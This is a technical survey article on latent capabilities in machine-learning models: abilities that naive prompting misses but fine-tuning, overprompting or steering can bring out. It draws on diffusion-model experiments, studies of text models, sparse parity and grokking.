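# Latent capabilities that precede reliable elicitation in large language models

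## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

A latent capability of a language model is an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out but some small intervention can. The intervention may be a reworded question, brief extra training, or a direct change to the numbers inside the network while it runs. Much of the interest in such capabilities comes from small artificial experiments. In one, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that they could get image-generating models to draw a new combination of size and colour by altering the models' internal states, well before the matching prompt produced it. They conjectured that generative models in general behave this way. To test the conjecture on large language models, researchers need to agree on what "having" an ability means, and they currently use the phrase in several ways.

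### Training and testing a language model

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces an answer. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the error is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.6 for a probability of 1/100. The pretraining loss is the average of these errors. It falls as training goes on, and researchers use it to measure a model's progress. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints,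 which let researchers test the model as it was after, say, 20,000 training steps.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the prompt "What is 23 + 34?", it may continue with "57" or with another question, such as "What is 41 + 12?", because worksheets list one question after another. Naive prompting means asking in this plain way and scoring the first answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a thousand sums with their answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, a program checks them by computing 23 + 34, and training makes the correct ones more probable.

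Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, so pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is right. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of 87%.

When k, the number of attempts, is large, however, even random guessing can succeed. The sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, so a program that picks one of those 179 values at random will give the right answer at least once in a thousand attempts 99.6% of the time. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model of this kind, whose output never depends on the question, and conclude that almost no claim about its abilities is true. They therefore require that success be reliable and that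 it not be a coincidence. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question, for example, will be right about 23 + 34 without adding anything. Their behavioural test is that the answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus".

Researchers can also examine a network's internal state, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the network processes an input such as "23 + 34". A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from that list, such as the last digit of the sum. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for use by steering, which means changing the internal state during the run and observing the output. If pushing the state from a final 7 towards a final 8 changes the answer from 57 to 58, the network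 probably uses that part of its state when it answers.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced the same difficulty with people. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker, free of distraction, slips and memory limits. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer a speaker's competence from it.

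Park and colleagues apply the distinction to neural networks with the example of a bilingual speaker, who speaks one language all day and gives no sign of knowing the other until a situation calls for it. Anyone who wants to measure the speaker's ability in the second language has to prompt for it.

Removing an obstacle may or may not reveal a hidden ability, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example of each outcome from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea what gravity will do, yet they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, and one possible reason is the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language instead.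 Even without the vocal obstacle, Nim learned only some words and short phrases and never mastered the syntax.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without referring to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe several obstacles that can keep a language model from showing its competence. One is an irrelevant demand in the test. Models often do worse when asked to reply "1" or "2" to indicate whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give the two sentences. Another is interference inside the network. A small network trained on modular addition (adding and keeping only the remainder, as on a clock face) can contain a general method for it and still score badly on new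 sums because memorised answers interfere with that method.

A third obstacle is too little computation, though it is more debatable whether failures of this kind hide an ability. A model that fails an addition problem when it must answer immediately may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps, as a student might with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf count this as a case of latent competence. But the written steps also give the model computation that a single pass lacks, so addition with and without them should probably be treated as two abilities and tested separately.

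Not everyone accepts that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that its failures are failures of competence. In response, the paper locates competence in the probabilities a model gives to strings of text, and performance in what it writes when prompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that cannot answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format but may still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) instead locates competence in a model's internal states. By that measure, models did better than their prompted answers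 suggested, and training them to follow instructions improved the answers but left the internal measure largely unchanged.

Katzir's objection is hard to refute outright, since nothing settles which of these layers deserves the name. But it is much weaker if each claim specifies the intervention, as in "this checkpoint gives no sums when asked plainly and gives correct ones after ten worked examples." Such a claim can be checked, and the definition of a latent capability at the start of this section requires nothing more.

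### Emergence and the order of onsets

Early studies of sudden abilities showed when a particular way of asking began to work, which is not necessarily when a model gained the ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. The researchers put two solved examples before each question, and the results apply only to that prompt format. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it.

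Their survey also reports that fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out intermediate results began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, whereas prompting them began to work on the three-digit test only at a size 1,700 times larger.

A method's onset is the point at which it first gets a model to do a task. The claim under test is that a stronger method has an earlier onset than naive prompting on the same task, meaning that it succeeds at an earlier training step, a smaller model size, or a higher pretraining loss. (Loss falls during training, so a higher loss means a less advanced model.) Both methods must be held to the same threshold for success, such as 80% correct.

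Some methods guarantee the order of onset. For example, pass@100 can never be lower than pass@1, so its onset can never come later, regardless of the model's abilities. The size of the gap and its cause are more interesting than the order.

The three scales also support different conclusions. A gap in training steps separates checkpoints of the same network, as in the image experiment, while a gap in size separates different networks. If a small model can add after fine-tuning and only a large one can add when asked plainly, the small model may have a hidden ability, but the large one did not necessarily go through a period when its ability was hidden. Size is also a poor stand-in for training. Wei and colleagues note that Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used a similar amount of computation.

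Pretraining loss seems to be the right scale for comparing models of different sizes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text with the same tokenization and architecture. Models with equal loss scored about equally on 12 prompted tests, whatever their size. On four of the tests, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

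Models can't be matched by loss if their training text or tokenizers differ, because their loss values aren't comparable. Average loss can also hide much about how well a model does arithmetic, which makes up very little of the text. The result also covers only prompting, and Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning. Models with the same loss may therefore perform alike under naive prompting but not under fine-tuning, the stronger method, and the claim needs loss to be a reliable guide for both.

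### Three readings of a gap

Suppose a researcher tests the checkpoint from step 20,000 on 100 two-digit sums, using naive prompting, and gets no correct answers. Fine-tuning a copy on 1,000 other sums raises the score to 90. With pretraining alone, the model doesn't reach 90 under naive prompting until step 60,000. Fine-tuning therefore reveals the ability 40,000 steps before naive prompting does, which is the order the claim predicts.

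The checkpoint may already have had the ability, but naive prompting did not elicit it. In that case, it could work out 23 + 34 but continued with another worksheet question instead of giving the answer, and fine-tuning taught it little more than to answer.

Another possibility is that the ability was partly there and the test was too coarse to detect it. In that case, the checkpoint gave the correct answer, 57, a probability of 2%, up from almost nothing earlier in training, but gave 56 and 58 slightly more. Scoring only the most probable answer gives a score of zero. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer rose among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. Coarse scoring does not explain every jump, since Du and colleagues still saw a threshold on two of their exam tests when they scored the probability of the correct choice.

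A weak tendency of this sort can grow quickly, as a formula from Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, makes plain. When reinforcement learning maximises a reward R while holding the model close to its starting point, the best attainable probability of an answer y is proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability before training and β sets how tightly the training holds the model. Take a reward of 1 for a correct sum, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. A sum that came out right 2% of the time now comes out right 75% of the time. One that came out right once in a million attempts rises only to about once in 7,000.

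The remaining possibility is that the strong method taught the model to add. The 1,000 worked sums cover about an eighth of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, which might be enough for a network to learn addition from scratch. If so, the result at step 20,000 is due to the fine-tuning, and pretraining had contributed nothing specific to addition.

A rise from 0 to 90 out of 100 after fine-tuning is equally consistent with a model that already had the ability and one that learned it during fine-tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with more data. They propose to distinguish elicitation, which gets a model to use an ability it already has, from teaching, which gives it a new one, by counting the bits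 of information that fine-tuning adds to the model.

Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviour that is already within reach more frequent, while creation brings new behaviour within reach. They acknowledge that this boundary depends on the budget. Someone who samples a hundred times will probably find an answer with a probability of 2%, but an answer with a probability of one in a million is out of reach for most purposes. A larger sampling budget could bring that answer within reach without any change to the network. There is therefore no sharp boundary between the second reading and the third, and a study that reports elicitation without stating its budget is incomplete.

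Further experiments can help distinguish an ability the checkpoint already had from one that fine-tuning taught it. The researcher could sample a thousand answers per sum from the checkpoint before fine-tuning and compare its accuracy with guessing, or fine-tune on 10 sums instead of 1,000. Running the same fine-tuning on a much earlier checkpoint would be more informative. If that copy also reaches 90, the model probably learned to add from the thousand sums. The LaMDA comparison has no such controls, but teaching seems the more likely explanation there because the fine-tuning examples spelled out the intermediate steps of addition.

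Forecasts of what a model could do depend on whether an ability is latent or still has to be taught. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computation. If the ability has to be taught, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. A developer who tests for a dangerous skill by asking plainly, and records a zero, does not yet know which case applies.

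## The synthetic experiment in which ability came before prompted success

Nobody knows exactly what a large language model learned from its training text. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all of their training data. They made small pictures of coloured circles, kept one combination of size and colour out of training, and then tried several ways to get the network to draw it. Their networks generate images, so any implications for language models are predictions for other researchers to test.

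### Three combinations for training and one for testing

The networks are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. During training, the network receives images with noise added and learns to predict the noise. It also receives a short list of numbers, the conditioning vector, which describes the image and takes the place of a text prompt. Here the vector gave the size of a circle and its colour, written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1.

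Each picture was 32 by 32 pixels and showed one circle at a random position. Park and colleagues generated 2,048 images per class and trained the network on three classes: large red, large blue and small red circles. They used the fourth class, small blue circles, as the test. The network had seen small circles and blue circles, so it could draw a small blue one if it had learned size and colour as separate properties.

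The researchers track progress in a "concept space", where each axis is one independent property of the images. With two properties, size and colour, the space is a square, with large red circles at one corner and small blue circles at the opposite corner. A separate classifier estimates the size and colour of the images each checkpoint generates, and the average of these estimates is that checkpoint's point in the square. The points from successive checkpoints form a learning path.

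Under the paper's definition, a network has the capability to alter a concept if, for any class in its training data, it can produce images of the class that differs from it only in that concept. The definition does not specify how the images must be elicited, so a network that draws small blue circles only after someone has changed its internal state still counts as capable.

Some concepts are easier to learn than others, and the paper measures this with the concept signal,

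σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

where z is the list of concept values and G is the program that turns them into an image. The signal is the amount by which the image changes when concept i changes slightly. A red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) give colour a strong signal, while a dull red of (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and a dull blue of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) give it a weak one. Park and colleagues varied the colour contrast and the size difference, and counted the training steps a network needed to reach 80% accuracy on the withheld class. Concepts with a stronger signal took fewer steps.

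### The sudden turn

When size has the stronger signal, a network given the vector for a small blue circle first draws small red circles. Its learning path heads towards the small red corner, one of the training classes, and then turns sharply towards small blue. Park and colleagues call the first part of the path concept memorization, and interpret the turn as the point when the network had separated colour from size.

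They could reproduce these paths with an equation in which the network moves towards a target that itself shifts. On the colour axis the target at time t is

d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e^(−(t − t̂))),

where z̃ is the wrong colour it starts from (0 for red), ẑ is the right one (1 for blue), and t̂ is the time at which the network learns the concept. Long before t̂ the target is red, and long after it the target is blue. The curves match well, but the researchers wrote the switch into the equation themselves, so the equation describes the turn without explaining it.

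Much simpler networks also produce bends. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*. They trained networks to return their input unchanged, using clusters of points that each lay along one axis, and tested them on a point that combined the axes. In a network with a single linear layer, the output on axis k approaches its correct value as 1 − e^(−aₖt), where aₖ is larger for stronger and more varied signals. The path therefore curves towards the stronger concept first. With more layers, the path can head towards the correct corner, turn towards a training class and then turn back. The same detour appeared when they repeated the three-out-of-four experiment with diffusion models. Since the path can bend even in linear networks, which have no prompt to interpret, a bend is poor evidence that a prompt is failing to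 elicit an ability the model already has.

Some of the suddenness also comes from arithmetic. In an earlier experiment with shape, size and colour, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that the three properties were right. Three probabilities of 0.5 give a score of 12.5%, and three of 0.9 give 73%. Their model learned to draw classes one property away from the training data after about 20 passes through the data, and a class two properties away after about 40, with colour as the bottleneck. They modelled this with n basic abilities, each of which has a probability p of appearing at any step and never disappears. The chance that all n are present after t steps is

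(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.01, a single ability has a 63% chance of being present after 100 steps, but three together have only a 25% chance. After 300 steps, the chances are 95% and 86%, so the combined ability starts late and then catches up quickly.

On this account, a failing network lacks one of the components, so no other prompt would help. Park and colleagues propose a second kind of failure, in which the network has every component but the prompt does not bring them into use. Researchers need an intervention to tell which kind of failure has occurred.

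### Other ways of asking

The experiment compared three methods on checkpoints from five training runs with different random starting points. Naive prompting supplies the ordinary vector for a small blue circle, with a colour such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

Overprompting uses an exaggerated colour instead. Park and colleagues tried five colours, from the ordinary (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to a vivid (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and recorded the highest of the five accuracies.

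The third method, linear latent intervention, is a form of steering. A small part of the network, the embedding module, converts the conditioning vector into an internal vector h, which the rest of the network uses while it removes noise. The researchers replaced h with

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large,

where h_blue is the component of h that points in the direction of vivid blue, and h_large is the component that points towards large size. They tried four values of α, from 0.1 to 4, and four of β, from 0.1 to 1.

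With naive prompting, some runs reached about 100% accuracy on small blue circles after roughly 8,000 training steps, and others failed. Overprompting and latent intervention both worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, regardless of the random start. That was also when the learning path turned. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens a prompt's effect on a diffusion model, also helped only after the turn.

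Park and colleagues concluded that the network learns in two phases, first to manipulate size and colour independently, and then to connect the conditioning vector to the internal representations that control them. To test this, they patched the embedding module from a run's final checkpoint into its earlier checkpoints. If the second phase consists mostly of learning that connection, the finished module should make an earlier checkpoint work with an ordinary prompt. This succeeded for some random starts, from about the same step at which the other two methods began to work, but failed for others. The only explanation given in the appendix is that the two roles "might" separate during training in some runs.

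Two further experiments made the prompts less informative and the images more realistic. Real captions leave out details, such as the colour of a red strawberry, which people rarely mention. The paper shows an image generator drawing a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. To imitate such captions, Park and colleagues trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the colour in some of the red triangles' vectors. When they then asked for a blue triangle, the result went from blue through purple to red as the hidden share rose from 0 to 100%. With the colour hidden in half of the red triangles' vectors, naive prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000.

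The realistic images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "female", "smiling" and "with hat". With naive prompting, a network that had seen no women in hats failed to draw them throughout 2 million training steps, producing women without hats instead. Latent intervention produced women in hats, with accuracy rising at around 500,000 steps. The paper is inconsistent about a second test, which withheld smiling women. According to the main text, the network learned to draw them, but according to the appendix, it had not fully done so after 2 million steps.

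The face experiment shows that the gap between the methods does not always close. In the circle experiment, naive prompting succeeded in some runs 2,000 steps later, but with the hat network it failed at every checkpoint.

### Four predictions for language models

If language models acquire abilities in the same way, four things should hold for a task such as two-digit addition.

1. Stronger elicitation succeeds earlier than naive prompting.
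2. Different methods of elicitation agree on the onset.
3. Before that onset, no method works.
4. After it, the model still has to learn the link from the input to its internal representation, so a small change at the input is enough to bring the ability out.

Prediction 1 is the least informative, since teaching or a best-of-several score would produce the same order.

Predictions 2 and 3 are more informative. Suppose that ten worked sums in the prompt begin to help at step 50,000, fine-tuning on ten sums works from step 20,000, and steering works from step 35,000. There would then be no obvious reason to pick one of these steps as the moment when the model became able to add. If unrelated methods all began to work at about the same step, that would be good evidence that something had changed in the model itself.

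Prediction 3 needs a restriction before it can apply to language models. Fine-tuning can teach a model a task outright, so "no method" must refer only to methods too weak to do that. The image experiment largely avoided this problem because overprompting and latent intervention, unlike fine-tuning, don't change the network's parameters.

Prediction 4 is that rewording a question, adding a few examples or training only the earliest part of the network should be enough to elicit a latent capability, without long retraining of the whole network.

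### How well the experiment supports them

Overprompting could hardly score worse than naive prompting in the circle experiment, because the five colours it tested included the ordinary blue and the researchers kept the best result. This makes the order of the onsets less surprising, but it does not explain the size of the difference. Trying five shades of blue would not make a network reliably draw small blue circles if it lacked the ability, and all five shades failed before about 6,000 steps.

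The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated. The researchers obtained the direction for latent intervention by passing (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) through the network's embedding module, and this is also the most extreme colour in the overprompting test. Both methods therefore push the network towards the same vivid blue, overprompting before the embedding module and latent intervention after it, so a large disagreement between them would be surprising.

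A more serious worry is that exaggeration could make up for an ability that is only partly formed. This can happen in the one-layer network that Yang and colleagues analysed. Let red be 0 and blue be 1 on the colour axis, and suppose that training has so far brought the network's response to a quarter of its proper strength. An ordinary request for blue then gives an output of 0.25, which a classifier would label red. Because the network is linear, a request four times as strong gives an output of 1, a perfect blue. Overprompting would therefore succeed well before naive prompting, even though the network has a weak response rather than a hidden ability.

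Diffusion models are not linear, and the results do not fit this explanation perfectly. If a weak response were growing smoothly, stronger exaggeration should elicit the ability earlier, but Park and colleagues report a sharp onset that hardly varies between methods. They also use this sharpness to distinguish their result from grokking, a delayed rise in test accuracy that other researchers have traced to gradual internal progress. However, their colour scale stops at 1 and they tested nothing beyond 0.95. Between steps 6,000 and 8,000, the network may therefore respond to colour correctly but too faintly, in which case the ability that Park and colleagues call hidden would be only half formed.

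The patching experiment is inconclusive because the patched module has had more training than the rest of the network. When a checkpoint from step 6,000 draws small blue circles with an embedding module from the end of training, its success depends partly on the thousands of steps in between. The rest of the network must also contribute, since the same module did not make much earlier checkpoints succeed. Most likely, the image-making part could already use a clean signal for "small and blue" by step 6,000, but the network could not yet supply one. This supports prediction 4 for the runs in which the patch worked and leaves the others unexplained.

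Okawa and colleagues also found a case in which the model had no latent ability to bring out. They trained it on data in which every red shape was large and every blue shape was small, so size and colour never varied separately. The model then drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on large blue triangles did not teach it to change size, even at the original learning rate, and adding other missing classes made it forget what it had learned before. Acquiring a separable ability seems to depend on having training examples that differ in one respect at a time.

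The largest obstacle to applying this result to language models is probably that language data rarely separate concepts so neatly. The circle networks had two concepts to learn, each with its own place in the conditioning vector, so a researcher could strengthen "blue" by increasing a number. The question "What is 23 + 34?" has no equivalent setting for requesting addition more strongly. The closest substitutes, such as worked examples or a firmer instruction, also change what information the model has. Okawa and colleagues compare their small networks to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and warn against applying their findings directly to large generative models.

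### The nearest experiments on text

No direct replication in a text transformer (the type of network behind current language models) seems to have appeared by late 2026. A replication would need a withheld combination of concepts, a series of checkpoints and several light interventions on each. Three studies come close and support the predictions unevenly.

The nearest match is a word puzzle in *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Each prompt assigns an invented ending to each of four words, for example "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up nouns and asks for the fourth, in this case big and many for the noun "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the most similar example, big and one, answers "wug-or-um". This error resembles the image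 networks' fallback to small red circles, although here the combination is missing from the prompt rather than from the training data.

The researchers followed OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, through its pretraining. At each checkpoint they blocked the model's access to one part of the prompt at a time and measured how much its preference between the two answers changed. At first the ending in the similar example mattered most. The word "many" in the question overtook it between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy in picking the right form out of four rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model did not write the form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Two other series of models, OLMo-3 and Comma, met all the study's criteria for this order, but 11 of the 16 series never passed its accuracy criterion.

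So the model's use of the prompt changes long before its answers improve, much as the image networks' learning path turned before naive prompting worked. Yang and colleagues then used further training on a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, to suppress the parts of the network that favoured copying. The model almost stopped attending to the ending it used to copy, but it still never wrote the right form. Practice did help the larger SmolLM2-1.7B. When 3% of its training text consisted of documents that defined endings and then used them, it went from almost no correct forms to 56% within 50 million tokens. That is about 1.5 million tokens of practice, which is a lot for training that is only meant to reveal an existing ability. The researchers conclude that training has to build the answer rather than unblock it, which counts against prediction 4 for this task.

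A result from the smaller model makes the conclusion less clear-cut. Practice documents worked just as well when every combination the model had to produce already appeared elsewhere in the same document. The model learned to produce missing combinations without ever practising this. It may have had part of what it needed and lacked the general habit of answering from definitions.

Patching gives more encouraging results. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. They used models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The probability of the right token stayed very low and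 then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For each jump, the researchers copied attention patterns, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction, from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. Copying the patterns of up to 16 components was enough to recover most of the missing performance.

The rest of the earlier network could evidently do the task once it attended to the right positions. But the patch again supplies something learned in later training, and it reaches back only one checkpoint. Pythia's checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment demonstrates only a very short hidden period. The onset also varied widely with the random start, and some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task. In the circle experiment, by contrast, the onset under stronger elicitation was nearly the same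 in every run.

These attention results also suggest that the unfinished part is somewhere other than the input, where Prediction 4 places it. In the image networks, the input stage converts a conditioning vector into an internal one. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested the equivalent components in a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. They gave a new network some components from a fully trained one, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. With the finished attention pattern, which also required the finished embeddings, the network learned quickly and without its usual plateau. With finished embeddings and output layer but untrained attention, the plateau remained. For this task, at least, the slow part was learning which tokens to combine, and better input representations of each token did not help.

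Methods that look inside a network also seem to start working at different points in training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read the right token from small transformers before the models could produce it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that a language model can represent a concept such as anger well before steering can make the model express it. This lag between reading and steering is not a problem for prediction 2, because a probe does not change what the model writes and so does not count as elicitation under the definition of a latent capability.

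## Learning that goes on while loss and accuracy look flat

Researchers have tracked several small networks through the long stretch of training when accuracy stays at chance, before it shoots up. The networks began learning long before any score moved, but what they learned during that stretch was often not enough to do the task. This learning was also often gradual, whereas the image networks began to respond to stronger prompting quite suddenly.

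Some accuracy curves look flat only because the scoring is coarse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates how such scoring can hide a rise in the right answer's probability from 0.01 to as much as 0.45. On other tasks the loss stays flat too, and finer scoring doesn't reveal any progress.

### A puzzle with no partial credit

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a puzzle of this kind, called sparse parity. The network receives a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and has to predict a label. The label is the product of the numbers in k fixed positions, which the network has to discover. For example, if the list has five numbers and the hidden positions are 2 and 4, the label is +1 when the second and fourth numbers agree and −1 when they differ. The list (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1) therefore has the label +1.

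Suppose a learner knows that position 2 matters but knows nothing about position 4. The fourth number is as random as a coin toss, so the label is +1 half the time whatever the second number is, and the learner's best guess is right 50% of the time. Guessing from positions 2 and 3 is also right 50% of the time. Likewise, in a puzzle with six hidden positions, a learner who has found five scores no better than one who has found none.

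The network does not appear to find the positions by luck, even though its accuracy doesn't improve as it gets closer to finding them. A random search through the 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50 would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million training runs. The time a run took also depended heavily on the network's random starting weights and much less on which examples it happened to see.

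Their explanation is that training favours the right positions from the start, while accuracy is still at 50%. Gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Consider a single artificial neuron that adds up the five numbers, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss falls when the output and the label agree in sign, the push on the weight at position i is the average of

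y · xᵢ · [total ≥ 0],

where y is the label, xᵢ is the number at position i, and the bracket equals 1 when the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

For position 2, the label times x₂ is x₂ · x₄ · x₂, which equals x₄ because x₂ squared is 1. A single number tends to be +1 when the total is positive, and the average is 3/16. For position 1, the label times x₁ is a product of three different numbers, which is less related to the total, and the average is −1/16. The weights at positions 2 and 4 therefore grow while the other three shrink, even though no weights would let a single neuron of this type solve the puzzle.

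Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two averages a Fourier gap, because mathematicians call the correlation between a function and a product of its inputs a Fourier coefficient. Here the gap is 3/16 − 1/16, or 1/8. For this neuron, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) as the puzzle gets longer. The noise in an average over m examples falls only as 1/√m, so finding the hidden positions takes about n^(k−1) examples.

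Full networks need roughly n^O(k) training steps, which means n raised to a power proportional to k. If that power is 3, a list twice as long takes eight times as many steps. Barak and colleagues observed this scaling in ordinary small networks and a simplified transformer, on puzzles with up to 30 positions and 4 hidden ones. On longer lists, training times grew faster. When the labels contain some noise, n^O(k) is close to the best that gradient descent can do on this puzzle.

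Most of these runs had a long plateau followed by a quick drop in error. For one idealised type of network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before success, compared with 50% for guessing. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily. In two of their network types, however, the error fell from the beginning.

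Someone who examined the weights during the plateau might be able to read off the hidden positions, but would then have to multiply the numbers without the network's help, so it is doubtful that the network has a latent capability at this stage. A better test is whether its outputs contain anything useful. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a close version of this test in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*. They trained a very wide network on a puzzle with 100 positions, 6 of them hidden, and then trained a much narrower network on its answers, taken first from one intermediate checkpoint and then from the finished network.

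They tried three intermediate checkpoints, from the beginning, middle and end of the sudden rise in accuracy, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the middle one enabled the narrow network to reach 100%. During the rise, the wide network's answers correlate with each of the six hidden positions separately, which reveals the positions. The correct labels never have these correlations. Partial knowledge can therefore be real and useful to another learner, but here it became useful only once accuracy was already rising, so this isn't evidence of a usable ability during the plateau.

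### Grokking, and a general method behind memorised answers

A stronger case for a hidden ability comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

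They took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, like a position on a dial with 113 marks. To add 100 and 20, it turns the dial by 100 marks and then by 20 more, which goes past the top and ends at mark 7, the correct remainder. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πj/113,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. The number j, called the frequency, sets how many marks the dial turns for each unit added. On any one dial some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five dials with different frequencies. Only the right answer gets the top score on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

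Nanda and colleagues knew the finished method, so they could look for it earlier in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly as an internal mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memory and more on rotation.

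| Epochs | Phase | Ordinary test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general method forms over about 8,000 epochs in which the ordinary training and test losses barely move. Test accuracy rises suddenly during the cleanup, when the network loses its memorised answers. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, drives this change because the general method, rotation, needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

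Restricted loss is also a kind of intervention, because it filters the output of an unfinished network. The filtered output starts to improve before the ordinary test loss does, which resembles a latent capability obscured by interference from memorised answers. But the filter itself adds information about the solution. It keeps five of the 56 available frequencies, one of 3.8 million possible combinations, and Nanda and colleagues knew which to keep only because they had studied the finished network. It also keeps only the parts of the output that depend on the sum a + b, and that dependence is much of what the network had to learn. The filter can't supply the whole solution, since restricted loss stayed high during memorisation, but the filtered score probably overstates what the network could do at that point.

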